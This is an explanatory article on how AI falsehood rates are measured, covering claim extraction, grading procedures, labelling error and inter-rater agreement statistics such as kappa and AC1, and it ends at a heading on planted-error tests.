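# Fact-checker disagreement and labelling error in measured rates of AI falsehood

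## How a falsehood rate is produced from a model's claims

A falsehood rate is the share of an AI system's factual statements that are false. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually publish it as a "hallucination rate" and use it to compare models. To calculate it, people or other language models split the system's answers into statements, check each one and record a verdict. Some of these verdicts are wrong or open to dispute, so a published rate depends on the checking as well as the system.

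In this field, a claim is a single statement from a model's output that someone can check on its own. A checker, either a human or a language model (called a model grader), gives a verdict on the claim. The recorded verdict is the label.

Most later work follows the pattern set by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) in *FActScore*. They had models write short biographies, broke each one into "atomic facts" and checked every fact against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit to check, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

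### One answer, step by step

Take an invented answer to a question about an invented bridge:

> The Hollin Bridge opened in 1931. Ruth Amsel designed the bridge and the town's water tower. It carries about 9,000 vehicles a day, and its opening ruined the local ferry trade.

Suppose that the date, the designer of the bridge and the traffic figure are right, that a different engineer designed the water tower, and that historians disagree about the ferries. Three of the answer's five claims are then true, one is false and one has no settled verdict.

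The first step is to split the model's text into separate claims, which can introduce errors. If the splitter takes "it" to mean the water tower, it produces the false claim that the tower carries 9,000 vehicles a day, which the model never made. Keeping Amsel's two designs in one claim can cause the opposite error, because a checker who finds her name on a page about the bridge may also accept that she designed the tower. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checkers repeatedly accept compound claims on partial evidence. *MedScore* (2025), which deals with medical answers, also reports claims that lose a condition and claims that appear twice, so that one error or success counts double. In *DnDScore* (2024), restoring lost context changed whether claims passed.

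How often splitting a text into claims fails depends on the text and on what counts as failure. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims against the 15 responses they came from and found one claim that misstated its source and three that were missing. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran one extraction system twice over the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. These results are compatible because a text can be split faithfully in several ways, but the choice of split can change the total number of claims used to calculate the falsehood rate.

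The checker then needs evidence. An old web page might put the bridge's traffic at 6,000 vehicles a day, and a checker who relies on it will mark a true claim false. The choice of source can matter more than the choice of model. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims from the same answers against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points. Some evaluators also count a claim as not supported when the search returns nothing, as in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025).

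Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to specify this step precisely for 1,913 claims from answers to Japanese questions. They accepted evidence only from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains, showed every annotator the same pages (at most ten per claim) and recorded the date as of which each label holds. The date matters because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time.

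At the verdict step, a checker may misread good evidence. If a page calls Amsel "engineer to the town waterworks", a hurried checker may take that to cover the tower and mark the false claim true. Such errors are hard to spot afterwards. *CAAFC* (2026) traces mistakes through an automated fact-checking system and finds that irrelevant search results lead to a visible "unverifiable" verdict, whereas errors in splitting or judging claims carry through to the final label with no warning.

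The last step is to count the claims, and the resulting rate depends on how the evaluator treats unsettled ones. The bridge answer has five claims, of which one is false and one is unsettled. Its falsehood rate is 20% if the unsettled claim counts as not false, 40% if it counts as false and 25% if the evaluator drops it. The rate can vary as much in real data. Niwa and colleagues' annotators found 929 claims supported and 250 refuted, lacked the evidence to decide 559, and considered 175 impossible to evaluate. The refuted claims make up 13% of the total, or 21% of the claims with a definite verdict. If the 559 undecided claims also count as false and the 175 that could not be evaluated are excluded, the rate is 47%.

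In a sample of 320 claims in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), the evidence contradicted only 9 and was inconclusive for 135. For later experiments, the paper merged both groups into a single "unsupported" label, which would cover 45% of that sample. An unsupported rate of this kind is a legitimate measurement, but it is not a falsehood rate because it includes claims for which the evidence was inconclusive.

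The rate also depends on whether claims or responses are counted. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5, 12.7% of the older model o3's claims are incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contain at least one major incorrect claim.

### A current grading procedure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document that came out with the model, is unusually open about the procedure and prints the grading instructions in full. For its tests on public question sets, OpenAI used o3 as the grader:

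1. The grader lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the question. It rewrites each as one self-contained sentence, replaces pronouns with names and lists repeated claims once.
2. OpenAI groups the claims into batches of ten and hands each batch, with the original question and answer, to an instance of o3 that can browse the web.
3. That instance runs at least one and at most three searches per claim and marks the claim true, false or unsure, with links and excerpts as support.

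The instructions include a safeguard against bad splitting. The grader should not count an error if the evidence contradicts a claim as listed but not the answer it came from. In the bridge example, the claim that the water tower carries traffic would not count as an error. To apply this rule, the grader must see the whole answer, which makes weaker graders less accurate. When Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, a small open model, a claim and the passage that decided it, the model labelled 54% of claims as supported. When they added the question and the full answer, the figure rose to 93%. The two commercial models in their test lost much less accuracy.

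OpenAI reports claim-level error rates from this procedure but does not explain in its description how it counts claims marked unsure. The later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead counts responses with any error, using conversations that users had flagged as containing factual mistakes. The company warns that these conversations are especially error-prone and that the results are not rates for ordinary use.

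### Who does the checking

Many research datasets use the published verdicts of professional fact-checkers at news organisations, who check public statements. According to *SoK* (2026), automated fact-checking systems often include a stage that matches a claim to earlier checks. The claims in a new AI answer usually have no earlier check to match, so someone has to check them from scratch. This may be a subject expert in specialised fields such as medicine, but elsewhere it is more often a paid annotator or the researchers themselves.

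This work is slow and expensive. Niwa and colleagues hired three annotators through a professional provider and paid about $7.50 per claim for all three verdicts. Min and colleagues recruited freelancers at $15 to $25 an hour, gave most biographies to one person each with Wikipedia as the only source, and spent about $4 per biography. They wanted to score 6,500 more biographies, which would have cost $26,000 at that rate, so they built an automatic checker. Most large evaluations now use model graders for the same reason.

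A model grader must itself be tested, because a language model may find another model's errors plausible. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that models without special training for the task lean strongly towards the verdict "supported". Human checkers can at least open the sources and argue about them, so testers usually treat human verdicts as correct and compare the grader's verdicts with them. Verdicts used this way are called reference labels.

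Reference labels can be wrong. OpenAI had human checkers independently judge the same claims as the grader it ran on real ChatGPT conversations, and the two agreed on 75% of them. Staff who reviewed the disagreements found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors than the humans did. OpenAI took this as grounds for confidence in the grader, but it is equally a reason for caution about the human labels. Readers cannot tell from the 75% figure alone whether the grader or the humans were wrong.

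### The two-by-two table

Suppose, with invented counts, that a checker labels 1,000 claims and we know which 100 of them are false. "Positive" here means marked false, just as a positive medical test indicates disease.

| | Really false | Really true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked false (positive) | 80 | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
| Marked true (negative) | 20 (false negatives) | 855 | 875 |
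| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a true claim marked false. A false negative, or miss, is a false claim marked true. The other quantities are ratios of these counts:

- The true rate, written π, is the share of claims that really are false: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- The measured rate, written p, is the share of claims marked false: 125 / 1,000 = 12.5%.
- Sensitivity, written Se, is the share of false claims that the checker marks false: 80 / 100 = 80%.
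- Specificity, written Sp, is the share of true claims that the checker marks true: 855 / 900 = 95%. The remainder, f = 1 − Sp = 5%, is the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged claims that really are false: 80 / 125 = 64%.

Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table and measure how accurate the checker is. Precision comes from the top row, so it also depends on how many of the claims were false. In this example, the checker correctly passes 95% of true claims, but more than a third of the claims it flags are actually true.

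Published figures show that such numbers are plausible. Zheng and colleagues report the share of unsupported claims that a grader wrongly accepts as supported, which equals 1 − Se if unsupported claims are treated as false. On a set of claims with human labels, this share was between 36% and 66% for the search-based systems they compared. Amatya and colleagues audited the precision of VERISCORE, the automatic checker of Song and colleagues. Two of the authors labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, VERISCORE's verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted and only 65% of those it had rejected.

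Papers differ on which verdict they call positive, so anyone using one paper's error rates in another's formula has to check the definitions first. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that the grader recognises a correct answer as correct. Under that convention, the checker in the table has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, the reverse of the values above. The meaning of "precision" also varies. Min and colleagues use "factual precision" for the share of a model's facts that the source supports, which describes the model under test, not the quality of the checker's flags.

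### Sampling error and labelling error

The measured rate in the table is wrong by 2.5 percentage points because the 45 false positives outnumber the 20 misses. This is labelling error. Sampling error has a different origin: an evaluator checks only some of the claims that a model could make, and another selection would have given a somewhat different rate. For n independently chosen claims, the standard error of the measured rate is

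√(p(1 − p) / n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of p.

If the same checker flags 25 of 200 claims, the measured rate is 12.5% and the interval runs from about 7.9% to 17.1%, which includes the true rate of 10%. If it flags 2,500 of 20,000, the measured rate is still 12.5%, but the interval narrows to between 12.0% and 13.0% and no longer includes the true rate. A larger sample doesn't close the gap between the measured and true rates, because each additional thousand claims adds, on average, 45 false positives but only 20 misses.

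The formula somewhat understates even sampling error. Claims from one answer share a topic and often share a mistake, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated claims. Niwa and colleagues draw their 1,913 claims from only 85 questions, so they resample whole questions when they test whether two results differ.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that every report with a confidence interval state which kind of randomness the interval covers, such as the choice of test items or repeated runs of the grader. Often readers don't have enough information to work out an interval at all. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the hallucination rate OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day of the launch. Two Stanford researchers told her that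 the system card did not give the number of test items, and without that number nobody outside the company can work out the sampling error, let alone the labelling error.

### Why two checkers disagree

Two checkers can label the same claim differently for three reasons, and the bridge answer has an example of each. One checker makes a mistake by misreading the page about the waterworks. On traffic, the checkers have different evidence because one finds this year's count and the other finds an old one. Each may have read their source correctly. On the ferries, careful checkers with the same documents could still disagree because the claim is contested. Historians have not settled it, and "ruined" is partly a matter of judgement.

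Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a search-based system, that their annotators had labelled as not supported. A specific sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotators had read the page and not found something that it should have mentioned if the claim were true. Five claims were subjective, one was irrelevant to the person described, and for one Wikipedia was inconsistent and partly wrong. The annotators had made errors on the last three. Fewer than half of these labels rested on a direct contradiction, though 30 claims from one system are too few for a general estimate.

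Checking a label a second time can catch a mistake, and having fact-checkers use the same sources and judge claims as of the same date removes many differences in evidence. Neither step helps much with contested claims, for which the evaluator can only adopt a labelling rule and state it.

The choice of rule for merging labels depends on which of these causes is assumed to be at work. Niwa and colleagues let a "supported" or "refuted" label override "not enough information", because the annotator who gave it had to record a passage as proof. They took a majority vote only when "supported" conflicted with "refuted". This makes sense if the other annotators overlooked the passage, but if the annotator who recorded it misread it, one wrong label overrides two correct labels of "not enough information".

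## What agreement between checkers says about their errors

The simplest way to look for labelling errors is to have two checkers label the same claims separately and compare the results. Many evaluators do this because it needs no reference labels, and they cite the agreement figure as evidence that the labels are sound. But when few claims are false, that figure can be very high even if the checkers rarely flag the same claims as false.

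Suppose, with invented counts, that checkers A and B each label the same 1,000 claims.

| | B marks false | B marks true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks false | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A marks true | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Both checkers report a measured rate of 1%. Nobody knows which claims are false, so we can't calculate either checker's sensitivity or specificity from this table.

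### The main statistics

Raw agreement, written Po, is the share of claims that received the same label from both checkers: (5 + 985) / 1,000 = 99%.

Much of this agreement would arise even if the checkers never read the claims. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the case of two people who put 95% of items in one category and 5% in another at random. They agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

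κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If A flags a share a of the claims and B independently flags a share b, then Pe = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). In the example this is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9802. The numerator is the checkers' agreement beyond chance (0.0098) and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (0.0198), so kappa is about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

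Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. One minus kappa is the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Here the checkers disagree on 1% of claims, compared with 1.98% expected by chance, so they disagree about half as often as two people each flagging 1% of claims at random.

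Positive agreement considers only the flags. It is twice the number of claims that both checkers flagged, divided by the total number of flags: 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 50%. If one of the 20 flags is picked at random, there is a 50% chance that the other checker flagged the same claim. The Jaccard coefficient instead divides the number of claims that both checkers flagged by the number that at least one flagged, which gives 5 / 15 = 33%. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that one author called the Jaccard coefficient "the proportion of agreement", a name that normally means raw agreement.

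The same calculation for claims marked true gives a negative agreement of 99.5%. Raw agreement is the average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by how often the checkers use each label. In the example, the weights are 1% and 99%, so raw agreement stays high even though half the flags have no match.

### More than two checkers

With three or more checkers, the usual approach is to count agreeing pairs. If m of R checkers flag a claim, the share of pairs that agree on it is

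[m(m − 1) + (R − m)(R − m − 1)] / [R(R − 1)].

When only one of three checkers flags a claim, 1/3 of the pairs agree. Averaging this share over all claims gives Po. Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula as before, with Pe = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of all labels that are "false". Suppose a third checker joins A and B and flags the five claims they both flagged, plus five that neither flagged. Every pair then has the same table as A and B, so Fleiss's kappa is again 0.49.

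Fleiss's kappa assumes that all checkers flag claims at the same underlying rate, so it extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, which allows each checker a different rate. Krippendorff's alpha also pools the flag rates. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, with the expected disagreement multiplied by n / (n − 1), where n is the total number of labels. This small-sample correction hardly matters for 1,000 claims, where alpha for A and B is 0.4952 and kappa is 0.4949. Alpha is more useful when some checkers skipped some claims, or when the labels include "unsure" and the evaluator wants a true–unsure disagreement to count less than a true–false one. Artstein and Poesio favour such weighted coefficients for many annotation tasks but warn that their values are harder to interpret.

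An average over pairs can hide one unusual checker. In a medical example that Vanbelle and colleagues rework, five obstetricians classified 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Four of them marked between 6 and 9 recordings abnormal, and the fifth marked 12. Average pairwise agreement was 73% with all five and 88% without the fifth, and kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.75. These figures identify the unusual obstetrician, but they cannot show whether the fifth was overcautious or noticed problems that the other four missed.

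### Why kappa falls when few claims are flagged

Suppose that A and B still disagree on ten claims, but both flag 495 and neither flags the other 495. Raw agreement is still 99%. Each checker flags half the claims, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is (0.99 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.98. Kappa has doubled, although the number of disagreements is the same, because it depends on how observed disagreement compares with the disagreement expected by chance. The observed 1% was about half of the 1.98% expected in the first example, but is one-fiftieth of the 50% expected here.

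Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990 as the first of two paradoxes of kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with two tables of 100 cases, both with 85% agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where the two answers are about equally common and 0.32 in the one where one answer is much more common. The second paradox is that kappa can rise when the difference between the checkers' flag rates grows. In two of the paper's tables with 60% agreement, kappa is 0.13 when the raters say yes to 60% and 70% of cases, and 0.26 when they say yes to 60% and 30%. The second effect is negligible at very low flag rates. If A flagged 15 claims in the first example and B flagged only five of those, kappa would go from 0.495 to 0.496.

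Whether the first paradox is a defect depends on what kappa is meant to measure. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives kappa from the raters' accuracy and the true rate, assuming that raters err independently and that each has equal sensitivity and specificity. For two checkers with 99.5% sensitivity and specificity, his formula gives a kappa of 0.98 if half the claims are false and 0.49 if 0.5% are. Kappa is therefore a poor measure of a checker's accuracy. But the precision of the checkers' flags also falls, from 99.5% to 50%, because correct flags become a hundred times rarer while false positives roughly double. An evaluator counting rare falsehoods can therefore reasonably treat the lower kappa as a warning that many flags are wrong.

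### Replacements for kappa

Several statisticians have proposed coefficients that stay high when one label is rare. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 50% regardless of how often the checkers flag something, so it equals 2Po − 1, where Po is the observed agreement. Any table with 99% agreement therefore has a PABAK of 0.98.

Gwet derives AC1 by supposing that raters flip a fair coin when unsure and are otherwise correct. When at least one of two raters guesses, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the average flag rate. This quantity is 1 when raters flag half the items and close to 0 when they flag very few. Chance agreement is then half of this, 2p(1 − p), which AC1 uses in place of Pe. For the first table, AC1 is (0.99 − 0.0198) / (1 − 0.0198), or 0.99.

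The third column below adds a case in which each checker flags five claims and they have no flag in common.

| | First example | Half the claims flagged | No shared flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 5 | 495 | 0 |
| Only A flags | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only B flags | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 985 | 495 | 990 |
| Raw agreement | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| PABAK | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
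| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Positive agreement | 50% | 99% | 0% |

PABAK and AC1 are almost the same in all three cases, even the one where the checkers never agree that a claim is false. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic as the most stable of the coefficients they compared, but it also comes to 0.99 in the third case.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace the problem to AC1's chance term, 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that two raters disagree if they label independently at the same rate p. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and it approaches 1 as the flag rate approaches zero even if the labels are unrelated. Two checkers who each flagged a random 1% of claims would score about 0.98. In Vach and Gerke's own example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and agree on 80%, the lowest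 agreement possible at those rates, which gives an AC1 of 0.76 and a kappa of −0.11. They also object to describing AC1 values with the verbal scale that Landis and Koch devised for kappa, which runs from "slight" to "almost perfect". They call the pressure to switch coefficients an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

Gwet defends AC1 on the grounds that kappa can be absurdly low for raters who agree on nearly everything. In his example, two raters agree on 94.4% of 125 people, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. But the raters never place the same person in the rarer category, so their agreement is no evidence that they can recognise it, though it is good evidence about the common category. Similarly, AC1 may be a reasonable summary of how consistently checkers label a typical claim, but a falsehood rate near zero depends on a few untypical ones. Reporting positive and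 negative agreement separately, as Cicchetti and Feinstein propose, therefore suits the study of falsehood rates better than any single coefficient.

### From disagreement to an error rate

Kaye (1980) argued in *Estimating false alarms and missed events from interobserver agreement* that researchers who code behaviour should care less about agreement coefficients than about how often observers record an event that did not happen or miss one that did. With some assumptions, researchers can estimate these error rates from disagreement between checkers.

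Suppose that two checkers each wrongly flag true claims at rate f and that their errors are independent. For any true claim, the probability that A flags it and B does not is f(1 − f), and the probability of the reverse is the same. They therefore disagree on

2f(1 − f)

of the true claims, which is close to 2f when f is small. If almost all claims are true and the checkers disagree on 1% of them, f is about 0.5%. If their false-positive rates differ, the disagreement is roughly the sum of the two rates.

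When 0.5% of claims are false, a false-positive rate of 0.5% makes the measured rate about twice the true one, even if the checkers miss nothing. Among 1,000 claims, each checker would flag the five false ones and about five true ones, and so report a rate of about 1%. The first table fits this account if the five shared flags are the real falsehoods and the ten others are false positives. Checkers with error rates this low would almost never wrongly flag the same claim if their errors were independent.

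Other accounts fit the table equally well. The checkers might never flag a true claim but miss half of the false ones. If 20 claims were false and each checker independently caught each one with probability one half, then on average both would catch five, each alone would catch another five, and both would miss five. Alternatively, all the claims might be true. Suppose 980 are easy to verify and the other 20 are so hard that each checker independently flags each one with probability one half. The expected counts are again five shared flags, five from each checker alone and 985 claims that neither flags.

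| What explains the disagreements | Claims really false | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent false positives, no misses | 5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Independent misses, no false positives | 20 | 2% | 1% |
| Guesses on 20 hard true claims | 0 | 0% | 1% |

The table of counts is not enough to show which of these accounts is right. Once the total is fixed, the table has three independent counts, but even if the checkers' errors are independent, there are five unknowns: the true rate and each checker's sensitivity and specificity. Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, similarly concludes that agreement data directly estimate accuracy under some rating processes but give only an upper bound under others. An evaluator could tell the three accounts apart by reliably rechecking the 15 flagged claims, because five, 15 or none of the claims would be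 false, depending on which account is right.

### Errors that checkers share

One relation between agreement and error needs no assumption of independence. If a claim has a settled verdict and two checkers give it opposite labels, exactly one of them is wrong. It follows that

average error rate of the two checkers = half the disagreement rate + the share of claims that both got wrong.

When two checkers disagree about a claim that has a settled verdict, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. With 99% agreement, that minimum is 0.5%. OpenAI's grader and its human checkers agreed on 75% of claims, so their average error rate was at least 12.5% if those claims all had settled verdicts. Agreement doesn't set a useful maximum, because checkers can agree on a wrong verdict.

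This can happen when both checkers rely on the same source. If A and B both use the outdated page about traffic on the Hollin Bridge, they will both mark the correct figure false. Suppose that three of the five shared flags in the first table arose this way and that all ten of the other flags were false positives. Only two claims would then be false, and the measured rate of 1% would be five times the true rate. Shared misses make the measured rate too low. If the web pages that both checkers consult repeat a popular myth, neither checker will flag the claims that repeat it. Ten such claims among the 985 that neither flagged would leave raw agreement, kappa and positive agreement unchanged.

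Fact-checkers who work from the same pages will usually agree more, but their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because a mistake in those pages misleads all of them. The problem is worse with two runs of one model grader, which share their training as well as their search results, so high agreement between them mainly shows that the grader is consistent. Human checkers can share blind spots too. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, make the same objection to treating agreement as a substitute for correctness. They instead hid claims with known answers among those their expert annotators had to label. Some of these hidden claims were real sentences into which the researchers had inserted an error. This test can expose a mistake that every annotator makes, if the inserted errors resemble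 the ones models produce.

### What an agreement report should contain

When a study counts rare errors, the full table of counts is the most useful thing to publish. Readers can calculate all the statistics above from its four numbers, but they can't recover those numbers from a kappa or a percentage alone. If checkers could also answer "unsure", the table needs a row and a column for that label, since dropping those claims or merging them with another label changes the measured agreement. With more than two checkers, a table for each pair shows whether one of them flags far more than the rest. The counts should come from labels recorded before the checkers discussed their differences, and readers need to know whether the checkers used the same evidence.

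The report must also explain how the evaluator chose the claims. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page from the University at Buffalo, suggests balancing positive and negative cases in a reliability study, because a skewed mix lowers kappa at the same percentage agreement. Balancing makes sense for comparing checkers, but the result does not apply to ordinary output. The two checkers with 99.5% sensitivity and specificity would have a kappa of 0.98 on a balanced set and 0.49 on answers with a true falsehood rate of 0.5%. Their positive agreement would fall from 99% to 50%.

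Random sampling can be expensive when checkers flag few claims. In the first example, 1.5% of the claims have a flag from at least one checker, so an evaluator would need about 6,700 randomly chosen claims to obtain 100 with a flag. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for three verdicts, this would cost about $50,000. Evaluators can save money by sampling a larger share of the claims that a first checker flagged. But readers can work out what the agreement would be on the model's usual output only if evaluators also draw some claims at random from the rest and report the counts and sampling fractions for each group.

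Agreement on flagged claims should be reported separately, with its own confidence interval. The 50% in the first example is based on 15 claims, and an exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 76%, even if the claims are independent. Vanbelle and colleagues say the standard interval formula works badly for raw agreement above about 90% and suggest resampling the data instead. They also warn that common statistical packages often calculate kappa's standard error as if the true kappa were zero, which tends to make the interval too narrow.

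## How far fact-checkers agree and how often they are right

Studies of how often fact-checkers agree seem to contradict each other. Two American fact-checking organisations gave conflicting verdicts on only one of the 749 claims both had covered, yet three professionals who researched the same 207 news articles agreed unanimously on only half of them. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the items and compared the verdicts. Fewer studies test checkers against known answers, and these reveal more about the errors checkers miss than about the true claims they wrongly flag.

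### Professional fact-checkers on public statements

PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker both grade statements by American politicians. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", and the Post awards one to four "Pinocchios". Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared their verdicts on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. According to Lee, Xiong and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix* (2023), two raters went through the titles of 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 Post checks and found 77 claims that both organisations had checked. The abstract of Lim's 2017 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gives a kappa of 0.52 and calls this much too low for social-science coding. The published abstract adds that the two organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious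 truths, but much less often on statements in the "half true" or "mostly false" range.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, matched fact-checks with software instead of by hand. They compared 11,639 checks by Snopes, a site that investigates online rumours, with 10,710 by PolitiFact, all from 2016 to 2022. They found 749 matches and read the pairs with different ratings to see why the ratings differed.

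Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, also used published verdicts from PolitiFact and the Post, on statements Donald Trump made during his first term as president. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, instead had three professional fact-checkers independently research articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, and rate each one true, misleading, false or "can't tell".

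| Study | Checkers | What they rated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact, Washington Post | 77 shared claims | Kappa 0.52 (2017 draft) |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes, PolitiFact | 749 matched claims | Same rating for 70%; one contradiction |
| Markowitz and colleagues | PolitiFact, Washington Post | 109 statements by Trump | Correlation of 0.45 between severity ratings |
| Allen and colleagues | Three individual professionals | 207 articles | All three agree on 49%; kappa 0.38 |

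Like the three professional fact-checkers, four journalists who checked the same articles for Allen and colleagues agreed only moderately. The average correlation between accuracy scores was 0.67 among the journalists and 0.62 among the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' scores correlated more strongly on non-political articles (0.69) than on political ones (0.56).

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between organisations concerns the rating scale. Of the 228 pairs that received different ratings in the study by Lee and colleagues, 98 differed because Snopes has labels that PolitiFact lacks, such as "miscaptioned" and "satire". In another 59, the organisations focused on different aspects of the same story. For example, both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim "false", but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because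 lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

Such differences do not affect a falsehood rate if both ratings count as false. They can affect it in the middle of the scale, where an evaluator has to decide whether to count "half true" as false. Markowitz and colleagues found near-perfect agreement on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but the Post's Pinocchios for statements PolitiFact rated "half true" looked almost random. The Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it half true because he had once received an award for donating land. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, responded to Lim's draft by calling the choice of a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method", and warned that editors' standards may shift over time.

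Matching errors also create apparent disagreement and apparent agreement between fact-checkers. In 57 of the 228 pairs, the software had matched claims that were not the same. In one pair, Snopes had rated "true" a claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and PolitiFact had rated "false" a claim that only one person died that day, verdicts that can both be right.

The pairs with identical ratings, which the researchers did not read in the same way, may also include false matches. When Lee and colleagues tried the software on Lim's hand-matched data, 75% of the matches it proposed were correct. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 pairs would be false matches, many more than the 57 they found. Two unrelated claims can easily receive the same rating because fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. Only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's concerned claims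 rated true or mostly true. The 70% agreement therefore includes some pairs in which the organisations rated different claims, which cannot show whether they agree.

The figure of one contradiction in 749 counts only pairs that still looked contradictory after the researchers had accounted for differences in scale, focus, wording and timing. The remaining dispute was over what Ben Carson meant when he wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took this to refer to illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American.

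In 13 further pairs, Snopes called a claim "unproven" and PolitiFact called it "false". A rule that counts only "false" would include these claims under PolitiFact's ratings but not under Snopes's. One such claim was that the rapper DMX received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact published its verdict three days after Snopes and cited the Snopes article. Later checkers often have more evidence, but their verdict is not independent of an earlier check they have read.

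Differences in how the studies selected material explain much of the remaining gap between them. PolitiFact looks for statements that contain a verifiable fact, and FactCheck.org, another American organisation, usually stops work on a claim that appears to be true. A comparison of published verdicts therefore covers only claims that both organisations considered worth checking and possible to judge. Allen and colleagues gave their checkers a harder task, because Facebook's algorithms selected the articles without such a filter and an article can contain several claims of varying accuracy.

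Their data also show how much depends on whether each item has one correct rating. Two of the three fact-checkers agreed on 42.0% of the articles, and all three gave different ratings to 8.7%. If exactly one rating was right for every article, at least one of the three labels was wrong in the first group and at least two in the second. The minimum share of wrong labels is then

42.0% × 1/3 + 8.7% × 2/3 ≈ 20%.

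But the line between "misleading" and "false" is not sharp, so some of these differences are probably not errors. The articles that divided the professionals were also harder for laypeople to classify. Politically balanced groups of 26, who saw only the headline, opening lines and publisher, matched the professionals' most common rating on 83% of the unanimous articles and 74% of the others.

Fact-checkers' published verdicts rarely conflict when reduced to true or false. Markowitz and colleagues took a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks of Trump and found that FactCheck.org had also covered 21 of the statements, eight of which Snopes had checked too. The fact-checkers did not disagree about whether any of these statements was true. But with only 21 statements, treated as independent, the true rate of conflict could still be as high as 13% at 95% confidence.

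Almost all this evidence concerns statements that turned out to be false, so it shows little about how checkers treat true claims, which make up most of a good language model's output. Markowitz and colleagues looked up 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and found one in the Post's database of false and misleading statements. The result is reassuring, but the search required a word-for-word match, and the Post may never have examined some of the statements missing from its database.

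### Experts tested with planted errors

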